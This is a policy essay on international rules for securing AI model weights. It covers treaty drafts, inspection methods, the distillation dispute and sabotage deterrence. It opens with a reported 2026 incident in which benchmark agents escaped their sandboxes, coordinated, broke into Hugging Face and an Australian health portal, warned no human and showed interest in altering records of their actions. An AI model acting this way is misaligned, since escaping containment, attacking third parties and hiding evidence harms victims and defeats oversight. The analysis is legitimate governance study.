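The incident that most alarmed foreign governments in 2026 was an attack by AI agents, not a theft. In July, OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit real security flaws. Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, exchanged messages and reached the open internet. Nearly 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face. No agent warned a human, and at least a fifth showed interest in altering the records of what they had done, according to METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes these findings and the reaction in China.

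Nobody stole any weights in the incident, but it gave other governments a strong reason to ask how safely American labs handle dangerous models. Any government that wanted to put pressure on Washington over a careless lab had a good opportunity in the summer of 2026.

The attacker and the victim were both American, so other countries had little to complain about at first. Australia had more reason to complain because an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal there, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions, and opened non-public files from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia began an inquiry.

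The Australian case is closer to the old law on cross-border harm than a theft of weights would be. A system under the lab's own control entered a foreign government's computers, so the damage did not depend on a thief's actions. In that respect the case resembles *Trail Smelter*. But the lab failed to contain its system, which is different from failing to secure its weights. An inquiry into what a company's agent did also falls far short of a claim that the United States broke international law by failing to supervise the company.

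OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, briefed the European Commission before disclosing the break-ins publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's public tone later sharpened. In September a spokesman, also addressing companies, said it was high time for developers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control.

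### What Beijing said about American labs

China had the most obvious political reason to complain. Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because the leading American models couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to help analyse the attack. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) covered this in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The experts quoted in the article presented the episode as a reason for openness and cooperation and criticised Western restrictions on Chinese models, but did not call for pressure on American labs.

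The story may also overstate how much GLM-5.2 helped. Hugging Face's head of machine learning said the model had helped the company contain the attack very quickly. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read the investigators' reports closely, found no evidence that open models had provided much defence during the attack. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 mostly to work out afterwards what had happened.

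Other Chinese coverage was mixed. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model, but a newspaper of the Ministry of Science and Technology reported the findings in strong but technical language and proposed no policy. In ChinaTalk's reading, Beijing understands that such attacks could eventually reach China but does not yet treat the matter as urgent.

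The Chinese Foreign Ministry had another chance to make demands of American labs in mid-September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others called for slower AI development, but its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, made none. On 14 September he warned against spreading "threat narratives", according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. A day later a reporter asked him about biological weapons made with AI. He replied that measures against loss of control had to keep up with the technology, and that a few countries or companies could hardly find an effective solution alone. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) reports that he wanted the United Nations to be the main forum.

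One Chinese measure did concern the security of an American lab's product. China's national database of software vulnerabilities classified a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a backdoor, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude at work. A commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, cites this and American restrictions on Chinese technology as signs of growing mistrust. The worry about a backdoor is that Claude might endanger the Chinese companies that use it, not that a third party could steal the model from Anthropic.

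Beijing has also faced complaints about AI and hacking. In November it protested when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called this a smear without evidence. The British claim was about what China might do with AI and did not address how well Chinese labs guard their weights.

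### The quarrel over distillation

The most heated dispute between governments about copied AI models concerns distillation. A White House memo raised the issue in April 2026. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a much more detailed joint advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale.

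The agencies said this had been going on since at least late 2024. They said Chinese developers sent their questions through several routes to get around access restrictions, and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. WSVN's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* quotes the advisory as saying the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

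That phrase comes close to the language of state responsibility. Albania lost the Corfu Channel case because the court concluded that it must have known about the mines. But the Americans were accusing Chinese companies of taking something, whereas a complaint about weak weight security would blame the government of the country where the theft took place. By the agencies' account, the American labs are the victims, and China is the country they would least expect to demand better protection for American models.

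The advisory recommended defences to American companies, so the US government evidently thinks its labs can do more to stop distillation. But it was advising companies in its own country, and the advice was about customers' accounts, not model weights.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusation had no factual or legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers' own reports showed them distilling Chinese models extensively. It accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect the business interests of a few companies. The ministry said China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*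 gives a full translation.

China openly threatened the United States with countermeasures in a dispute over the copying of AI models, but it was responding to possible American sanctions. China's ministry didn't describe the countermeasures, and they could turn out to be only retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. It also objected that some American companies impose "broad geographical restrictions" in their user agreements. This is a complaint that American labs shut too many people out, which is nearly the opposite of a complaint about lax security. A ministry could consistently want both wider access to a model and tighter protection of its weights, but China has publicly asked only for wider access.

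The Foreign Ministry's response on the same day was milder. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she had not read the specific reports but hoped the United States would refrain from unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Both ministries said China wanted to keep talking.

### A channel for bad news

Less than three weeks later, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American side calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, and said it respected the American choice of words (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

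Weight security could easily come up in the US-China AI dialogue. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides might discuss uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. A gang obtaining a stolen model would be an obvious example of such spread. But neither government has publicly listed weight security as a topic, let alone made it a condition for something else.

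In November, Bessent said that the United States and China had established the dialogue and were setting up the direct channel so that each could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

It isn't settled which incidents would count. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's version, the theft of a dangerous model might not count until somebody used it. By then the other country would have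 lost the time it had to repair its systems.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries now allow. If he is right, these talks are unlikely to produce an agreement on inspecting each other's labs soon, but a promise to warn each other may be possible.

Even that promise depends on what the governments know. Triolo pointed out that both would first need domestic rules requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents. Days after the summit, Khanna sent the labs letters asking for the kind of information such rules would produce.

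## What weight-security rules have been proposed for international agreements?

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted several treaties on advanced AI, most of which touch on security. No government is known to be negotiating from any of these drafts. They still show what a binding rule on weight security might look like, and how hard it is to write one precise enough to tell whether a state has broken it.

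*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on all AI systems above a certain size and safety rules for those just below it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals of the previous two years and added its own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would allow large models to go ahead if they pass audits. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The proposed coalition would start with the United States and China.

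| | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | All parties, for civilian and military AI | All parties, for civilian and military AI; must include the US and China | The US, China and as many other states as will join |
| Threshold (training operations) | Safety rules from 10²¹, ban above 10²⁴ | A figure that AI safety institutes would set | Monitoring from 10²², ban above 10²⁴ |
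| Security standard | "Information security requirements", no level given | Compulsory security audits, no level given | None for developers |
| Who checks | Evaluators and an agency still to be negotiated | Accredited private auditors | Inspectors who check training and chips, not weight security |
| What follows a failure | Negotiation; reports of suspected dangerous AI go to the UN Security Council | States enforce the rules; a pause depends on the audit of the model | Sanctions for any violation; sabotage or force only against superintelligence |

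### Which models would the rules cover?

All three drafts sort models mainly by the computing power used to train them. Officials can measure it, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists.

Miotti's safety rules start at a very low threshold, 10²¹ operations. By Scher and colleagues' figures, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach it in less than a day. A university department might therefore have to prove that it protects a model even if nobody would want to steal it. The draft also bans the development, use and possession of models above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that between 50 and 100 models had passed by mid-2025. The models that make weight theft an international concern, such as Mythos Preview, are almost certainly above that limit. Their owners would have to delete them, and inspectors could not confirm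 that every copy was gone.

It would make more sense to base the threshold for weight security on what a model can do. A limit on training has to apply before anyone can test the model, but once a lab has weights worth stealing, testers can find out how dangerous they are. The lab would still need to protect the weights during training, before test results are available.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is a strategy for governments, not a draft treaty. It introduced MAIM, the idea of deterrence by sabotage, but it also recommends that governments keep dangerous weights away from terrorists. It sets a red line for open-weight models based on ability, under which developers should not release the weights of a model with expert-level skill in virology.

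It may be hard to tell when a model has crossed that line. Scholefield and colleagues discuss researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model isn't necessarily dangerous because it passes a test of dangerous knowledge, although one that fails is probably safe in that respect. A model may answer questions about viruses well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti prefers tests that could persuade a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Without such a trial of the 2026 models, a government that wanted to allow a release could still dispute that a model had crossed the line.

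Scher and colleagues suggest several steps that governments could take today, including US work with China on standards for open-weight models that might help someone build biological or other weapons of mass destruction. A ban on publishing such models would achieve little without weight security, because a thief could post the same weights online. But a state that adopted the ban could object to the theft of such a model without contradicting itself.

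### How secure would the weights have to be?

None of the three drafts specifies which attackers a lab must be able to stop. Miotti mentions information security only as one example of the safeguards a state might require, alongside risk assessments and outside audits, so a state could arguably comply by requiring other safeguards instead.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would make security audits compulsory. They point out that dangerous industries already have such audits and that American inspectors check the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants. But the treaty doesn't yet include a security standard for auditors to check against.

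It is also unclear what would happen to a lab that failed its security audit. In their summary, Scholefield and colleagues give a network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. But their detailed recommendations tie the pause to a separate audit of the model, when the institutes conclude that the model itself is too dangerous. A lab whose model passed that audit could fail the security audit without any stated consequence. The institutes might reply that they must consider malicious use, and that weights which are easy to steal are easy to misuse. That reading is sensible, but a lab facing an expensive pause would contest it.

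The MIRI draft sets no weight-security standard for developers. It requires "robust security practices" only from the coalition's technical body. A separate list of steps for today includes better security for AI projects, to keep models from terrorists and rogue states.

This gap is serious because a halt would make existing weights more valuable to a thief. A thief's advantage normally ends when an equally capable open-weight model is released. If a treaty stopped everyone from training better models, that release might never happen, and the closed models that led at the time of the halt would keep their lead, perhaps for the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

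The chip controls proposed by Scher and colleagues would partly limit what a thief could do with a stolen model. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, so a thief would struggle to run the model for thousands of users or train it much further. Small-scale use would remain possible, because sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Scher and colleagues accept a similar limit for weights that developers have already published. They concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using those models, and aim only to prevent large modifications by banning further training above 10²³ operations.

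The draft would also create new copies of model weights to guard. During a monitored training run, the technical body may ask for checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights, including the final model. Under one article, parties will not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. Another article requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, that could include the checkpoints. New models under this agreement would be small by the standards of 2026, which limits the danger, but negotiators would have to resolve the conflict between the two articles before any lab handed over its weights.

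Governments and companies have mentioned weights more directly in non-binding texts. In their Hiroshima process code of conduct for AI developers, published in October 2023, the G7 countries asked for robust security controls, which "may include securing model weights and algorithms, servers, and datasets". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to invest in safeguards against hackers and disloyal insiders "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The promise covers only weights that a company keeps to itself, so Z.ai could publish the weights of GLM-5.2 without breaking it.

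In the Seoul commitments, each company promised to define intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that threshold. However, the companies choose their own thresholds and judge their own compliance, and Anthropic has since loosened its rule on pausing. The Hiroshima and Seoul texts are useful evidence of what a careful lab is expected to do, but they give other governments no right to insist on it.

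### How do the nuclear rules word the duty?

Two nuclear texts that bind states cover the guarding of dangerous items. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a smuggling network led by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, while working for a Dutch company. His case is perhaps the closest nuclear parallel to weight theft, since the Dutch still had their designs afterwards.

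The resolution obliges every state to maintain "appropriate effective measures to account for and secure such items", meaning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their means of delivery, and related materials. A Council committee collects reports on what states have done, but it doesn't inspect sites or impose sanctions.

A lawyer might argue that UN Security Council Resolution 1540 already covers some model weights. Its definition of related materials includes technology on a national control list that could be used to design or produce nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a state listed the weights of a model that could design a biological weapon, the resolution might oblige that state to secure them. This reading would stretch a text that the Council wrote with centrifuges and pathogens in mind, and a state could avoid the duty by leaving the weights off its list. A new resolution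 on weights would be much clearer, but any permanent member could veto it.

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material dates from 1980 and at first dealt mainly with material in international transport. In 2005 its members agreed to extend it to civilian material and facilities within their own borders. The amended text requires each state to maintain an "appropriate physical protection regime" whose aims include "protecting against theft and other unlawful taking". The state should base this protection on its own current evaluation of the threat. Responsibility for the regime "rests entirely with that State".

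After a theft, a member must inform the other states concerned as soon as possible and cooperate in recovering the material. The duty to inform would apply well to weight theft, although nobody can recover stolen weights in the same sense.

The convention has no inspectors of its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams to review a country's nuclear security only at that country's invitation. Members can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but the convention lets them opt out, and many have. No state seems to have faced sanctions under the convention for guarding its nuclear material badly.

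For AI, requiring "appropriate" protection has a clear advantage over listing technical measures. The 2005 amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force, and a list written for AI labs would be useless after that long. But a complaining state could seldom prove that another state's protection was inappropriate. A treaty on weights could avoid both problems by specifying the kind of attacker labs must defend against, without prescribing the methods. For example, it might require protection against criminal syndicates (SL3) for any model that can break into hospital networks with little human help.

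### How could inspectors check a lab without learning how to rob it?

Suppose a treaty contained that rule and foreign inspectors had to confirm that one lab complied. They would have to work through several steps, most of which would also help a thief:

1. The lab declares where it keeps the weights. Checking the declared copies, as inspectors check a store of plutonium, would not reveal a theft or an undeclared copy.
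2. The inspectors therefore study the defences: the network, the list of people with access and the way the lab stores its encryption keys. With the same information, a spy would know whom to bribe.
3. They test the defences by attacking them. If they succeed, they know a way in before the lab does, and they could keep it to themselves.
4. They report the result. A detailed report would guide any thief who obtained it, while a bare "pass" or "fail" would require the complaining state to trust the inspectors.
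5. They return regularly, because each change in software or staff can open a new hole.

Even after the lab repairs a weakness, the inspectors still know how the rest of the building and network are laid out, which could help their government steal the weights. The host state has to weigh that risk against the benefit of inspections. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals have a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights each year and inspections would halve it. If inspections raised the yearly chance of theft by the inspectors' government by more than five percentage points, they would do more harm than good, even if the host state feared both thieves equally. A host state would probably fear a rival government more than a gang, so a smaller increase could outweigh the benefit.

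The risk added by foreign inspection depends on how good the lab's security already is. A leading intelligence service can probably break into a lab at SL3 already, so its inspectors gain less from a visit. At a lab close to SL5, the same visit could reveal the information the service still needs to break in. States could therefore accept foreign inspection more easily under a treaty that requires security against criminals than under one that requires security against spies.

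Scholefield and colleagues would give the work to accredited private auditors under public oversight. They cite the view that security audits are less likely than audits of models to need sensitive information. This seems doubtful for weight security, because anyone who properly tests a leading lab's defences learns some of its most sensitive information. A firm that audited several labs would be an attractive target. It is also unclear who would oversee the auditors. China, for example, had no official national AI safety institute in early 2025, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

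Inspectors could also examine the host state's supervision instead of the lab. Under a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others, which Scholefield and colleagues review, an international organisation would certify states that meet common standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Foreign experts would then need less secret information about any particular lab, but the complaining state would have to rely on the host state's own inspectors, whom it may not trust.

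### Watching the exits

A 1987 arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union suggests a less intrusive method. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile plants, weigh large vehicles as they left and sometimes X-ray them, but they had no right to go inside.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a comparable approach to AI, using strong security to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. They aim to ensure that every running copy of a model is known, but the same arrangement would protect the weights from theft. The MIRI draft already requires each state to submit a register of large chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. Negotiators could add a rule that the weights of dangerous models may be kept only at registered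 sites.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a limit on how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else, so they can answer users' questions but can't usefully join a larger training run. The limit would also slow down a thief. A connection of one megabyte per second could carry about 250,000 tokens of text each second, at four bytes per token, but copying two terabytes of weights through it would take more than three weeks. Inspectors could check the connection at the wall without learning how the lab has arranged its defences inside, though they would still need to stop employees from carrying the weights out on a disk.

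This arrangement would give labs less flexibility in where they run their models. A company with customers around the world wants copies of its model in many data centres, and each registered site would need guards, monitors and the host government's consent.

Other proposals would automate the checking. Some would use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from each of them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "speculative but increasingly plausible" idea in which AI inspectors would read code and commands on site and give foreign governments only a verdict. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting model. A model that is good at finding weaknesses in a lab's network is also good at exploiting them, so a lab might hesitate to let one in after the escapes of 2026.

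The published estimates suggest that the simplest methods could start soon, while the ones that reveal least are years away:

| Method | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections, cameras and counts of chips | Could begin immediately, if states grant access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Strong precedents; likely to be effective (Scher and Thiergart) |
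| Limits on data leaving a group of chips | Probably feasible with minor changes to existing technology (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version, then fitting (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Monitoring built into chips and able to resist capable states | Two to five years of development, with little progress by late 2025 (Scher and colleagues) |
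| Trusted execution environments | Basic versions soon, but present chips may not withstand state attackers (Scher and Thiergart) |
| AI inspectors | No date given (Hendrycks and colleagues) |

Most of these estimates are from 2024 and concern checks on chips and training, so they are only a rough guide to weight security. Registering a data centre does not by itself make it hard to steal from. Scher and Thiergart also list protecting weights from theft among the work that developers must start early.

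Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. For weight security, however, a host state fears that access. A first agreement might therefore rely on guarded exits, whistleblowers and invited reviews like those of the IAEA, and let the host state test a lab's inner defences itself.

### What would happen to a state that failed?

Under Miotti's draft, states that disagree about the treaty would consult and settle the matter peacefully. The draft also requires every state to prepare an emergency plan for stopping the spread of a dangerous model. Its example is withdrawing online access to the model, which would not affect a stolen copy.

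The MIRI draft has a much faster procedure. A state that suspects a violation notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the dispute can go to the executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The council can demand more monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes.

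Weak weight security would not justify a Protective Action, because the draft reserves such actions for stopping the development or deployment of superintelligence. A thief who used stolen weights in a large forbidden training run could become a target, but the lab that lost the weights could not, unless it was breaking the training rules itself. The lab also could not face sanctions for careless security, because the agreement imposes no security duty on it.

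The council also decides by consensus, so the United States could block a finding against an American lab, and China could block one against a Chinese lab. This would make the rules hardest to enforce against the two countries with most of the leading labs.

### Would a treaty make pressure more legitimate?

In the hypothetical case of the lab at SL2 whose model can attack hospitals, the complaining state would be in a much stronger position if both states had ratified a treaty requiring SL3 for such a model. It could show a breach before any theft by pointing to a failed audit. The host state could no longer claim that its labs' security was for it alone to decide, because it had accepted an obligation. The complaining state's own labs would be under the same rule, which would answer the charge that it was really trying to hold back a competitor.

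The complaining state would also have more lawful ways to respond. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach can entitle a specially affected party to suspend the treaty between itself and the state at fault. If the treaty had promised the host state chips or technical help, the complaining state might be able to withhold them. Countermeasures usually lack a legal basis before a theft because no breach has occurred, but under such a treaty they would become plausible too. A good breach clause would specify who may respond and how. For instance, it could give the host state six months to repair its defences before it loses chip imports.

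The same clause would restrain the complaining state. If the treaty requires consultation and an independent finding, a government that imposes penalties based only on its own evidence looks less legitimate than it would have without a treaty, because it has skipped a procedure it agreed to follow.

A breach does not make force lawful either. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't authorise such attacks, and many governments condemned them. To address this problem, the MIRI draft would have its members agree in advance not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. But the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, and members could not agree to remove the Charter's protection from a country that never joined their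 treaty.

Peaceful pressure is also harder to apply to countries outside the treaty. A complaining state can't accuse them of breaking a treaty they never joined, and states with careless labs may be the least willing to join. Members could offer them chips, money and engineers in return for joining, or refuse to trade in AI products with them, as Trager and others propose. Only the UN Security Council could impose the duty on all countries.

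How much a treaty helps depends above all on its wording. If it required only "appropriate" security, the complaining state would still have to argue about what a reasonable government would do, though with a firmer legal basis and perhaps a court to hear the case. A state that wants to enforce weight security later needs the treaty to specify the level of protection and the means of proving a failure, and it has to secure those terms while the other side is still willing to sign.

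## Would a rival want the weights secured, and would pressure achieve it?

A treaty on weight security needs rivals to agree, and a rival has reasons both to want one and to oppose it. If a foreign lab guards its weights badly, a criminal gang may steal them and use them to attack the rival's hospitals. But the rival's own spies may also steal them, and get a frontier model for a small fraction of what the lab spent. The rival's government may therefore complain about the lab's security while hoping it isn't fixed.

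### Three possible outcomes

Let *H* be the harm that the rival expects from third parties: the chance that one of them steals the weights, multiplied by the damage this would do to the rival. Let *V* be the value that the rival expects from its own access: the chance that its spies succeed, multiplied by what the model is worth to it, minus the cost of the operation. If an outcome in which nobody steals anything counts as zero, the rival can expect the following:

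| Outcome | Who can steal the weights | What the rival expects |
|---|---|---|
| Open to all thieves | Third parties and the rival | *V* − *H* |
| Closed to third parties only | The rival | *V* |
| Closed to everyone | Nobody | 0 |

If *V* and *H* are both above zero, the rival does best when the lab keeps out everyone except the rival. The rival prefers full security to none only if *H* is larger than *V*.

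Suppose that a gang has a 10 percent chance of stealing a powerful hacking model and would then do $20 billion of damage in the rival's country, so *H* is $2 billion. The rival's spies have a 50 percent chance of stealing the model, which would be worth $6 billion to the rival, so *V* is $3 billion if the operation costs almost nothing. The rival then expects to gain $1 billion if both the gang and its spies can get into the lab, $3 billion if only its spies can, and nothing if neither can. It would therefore prefer that the lab stay open to both than be secured against both.

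Now suppose the model could also help someone start a pandemic that would cost the rival $1 trillion, and there is one chance in 200 that a thief steals the model and succeeds. This adds $5 billion to *H*, so the rival expects to lose $4 billion if the lab stays open, and it would prefer the lab sealed. But if the chance is one in 2,000, *H* is $2.5 billion and the rival prefers the open lab again. All these figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for pandemics, so analysts in the same government could reasonably disagree about whether it should want the lab sealed.

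Access to the weights is very valuable to a state that has plenty of chips but weaker labs, and worth little to one whose own labs nearly match the foreign one. A stolen copy might also help the rival find and fix the security holes that a criminal gang would attack, which would give it another reason to want the lab to stay poorly secured.

### Who would sincerely ask for what?

The middle outcome is possible because there are different levels of security. A lab at SL3 can probably stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee, but a leading intelligence service can still get in. A rival with such a service can sincerely ask the lab to reach SL3, but it has little reason to ask for more, because SL4 would stop most of its ordinary operations and SL5 nearly all of them.

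A rival may want the weights secured if it fears another capable state. Any leading intelligence service could steal the weights from a lab at SL3, so the rival has to weigh the harm it expects from other states' access against the value of its own. A European government that can buy access to an American model gains little by stealing it and may worry a lot about Russia getting a copy, so its request for SL5 would be believable. The strictest demands are therefore most credible coming from the host state's friends, who are also the least likely to back them with threats.

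A state with a weak intelligence service can't hope for security that keeps criminals out but still lets its own hackers in. If those hackers are no better than a criminal gang's, SL3 keeps out both groups.

Outside estimates mostly put the leading labs between SL2 and SL3, so the labs may not reliably keep out a capable criminal gang. A rival with a strong intelligence service would therefore gain if the labs reached SL3, but it may see no urgency because its own spies can probably get in already. This could help explain why Beijing has publicly asked for wider access to American models but never for tighter protection of their weights. Chinese officials may also think the danger is still distant, or may not want anyone to make the same demand of Chinese labs.

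### Why would the host state distrust the request?

The host state can find a hostile motive in whatever level of security a rival asks for. A request for SL3 could suggest that the rival wants to steal the weights itself while keeping them from other thieves. If the rival asks for SL5 instead, the host state can suspect it of trying to slow the lab down, since security at that level takes time and money.

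The host state can do what the rival asks without trusting it, because a gang that could attack the rival's hospitals with stolen weights could attack the host state's too. Both governments are better off if a lab moves from SL2 to SL3, and their interests diverge only above SL3. Distrust does more harm when the rival wants its own inspectors to check the result.

A rival that sincerely wants the weights secured could do some things that a thief would avoid. It could warn the lab about gangs that are preparing an attack, or hold its own labs to the same standard. Most convincingly, it could report a flaw that its own spies might have used. Even that would not prove sincerity, because a rival that knows of several flaws could report one and keep the others to exploit.

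### Keeping out terrorists but not superpowers

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that introduced MAIM (deterrence by sabotage), comes close to recommending the middle outcome for everybody. Hendrycks has argued that protecting against terrorist groups and insiders, at SL3 or SL4, is much more important than reaching SL5, which he considers extremely hard. He reasons that great powers can deter each other from using a dangerous model, while nobody can reliably deter a terrorist group.

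The strategy also makes use of the weakness that remains. A state that can sabotage a rival's AI projects can use that threat to demand information about them and press for inspections. The possible attacks form an escalation ladder, from espionage and covert tampering to the destruction of data centres.

Theft of weights also belongs on this ladder. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that China could probably steal an American model and so stay competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A commenter below their essay, who writes as one of the strategy's authors, replies that stealing weights is "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the capability gap between states. On this view, theft by a superpower can even be stabilising, since a state that has copied the leader's model has less reason to bomb the leader's data centres.

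A host state can agree to keep the weights from terrorists, but if it leads in AI, it is unlikely to accept that its main competitor should be able to take that lead by stealing them.

### Could threats of sabotage make a lab safer?

MAIM is a response to a state's bid for AI dominance, not to careless security. But a rival could use the same method against a lab with weak security, threatening to disrupt its training runs until it protects its weights. Even leaving the law aside, such threats look like a poor way to get the weights secured.

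Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM threats are credible even when the stakes are world domination. The victim might retaliate, and the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If so, they would be very unlikely to risk nuclear war because criminals might steal a lab's weights. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

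Critics also object that nobody knows exactly what would provoke a rival to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI advances gradually and a lab's defences weaken gradually. A lab that could stop a gang in spring may be unable to by autumn because the gang has better tools. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who hasn't heard of it. The managers of a private lab could easily cross a foreign government's line without knowing it existed.

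Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that threats are useful even against a state that carries on, because it has to spend resources protecting itself.

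These answers are reasonable when the aim is to stop a state from doing something, but weight security requires a state to build something, and the builder needs to know how much is enough. A vague threat might make a lab add security measures without knowing which attackers they have to stop. The extra burden is no advantage either if it uses up the money and engineers the lab needs to secure its weights.

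Carrying out the threat wouldn't do much to protect the weights. An attack that ruins a training run leaves the finished model on the lab's servers, where the gang can still steal it. If the attack also damages the lab's network or distracts its security staff, it may make the theft easier.

The threat of sabotage has another drawback for the rival, which can only carry it out if it can get into the lab. If the lab seals itself off completely, the rival loses both its access to the weights and its leverage, so it has another reason to want security at SL3 but no higher. But the threat gives the host state a new reason to go past SL3 and lock the saboteurs out. This makes the two governments less likely to settle on SL3, the one outcome on which they might have agreed.

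*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about MAIM as a whole. A balance of sabotage threats is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can disrupt them, and very strong security makes both harder. The paper cites three precedents for sabotage: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. In all three cases the attackers wanted to stop the programme, not to get its owner to guard it better, so the cases are poor evidence that sabotage can improve anyone's security.

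### When better security looks like preparation for a secret lead

Suppose a lab moves its best model to an isolated network in a guarded building, stops talking about its results and removes staff with family in the rival country. These could all be sensible steps towards SL5, but a government might also order them if it were about to try for a decisive lead in secret. The rival would lose its chance to steal the model and much of its knowledge of what the lab was doing.

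Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects against sabotage in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

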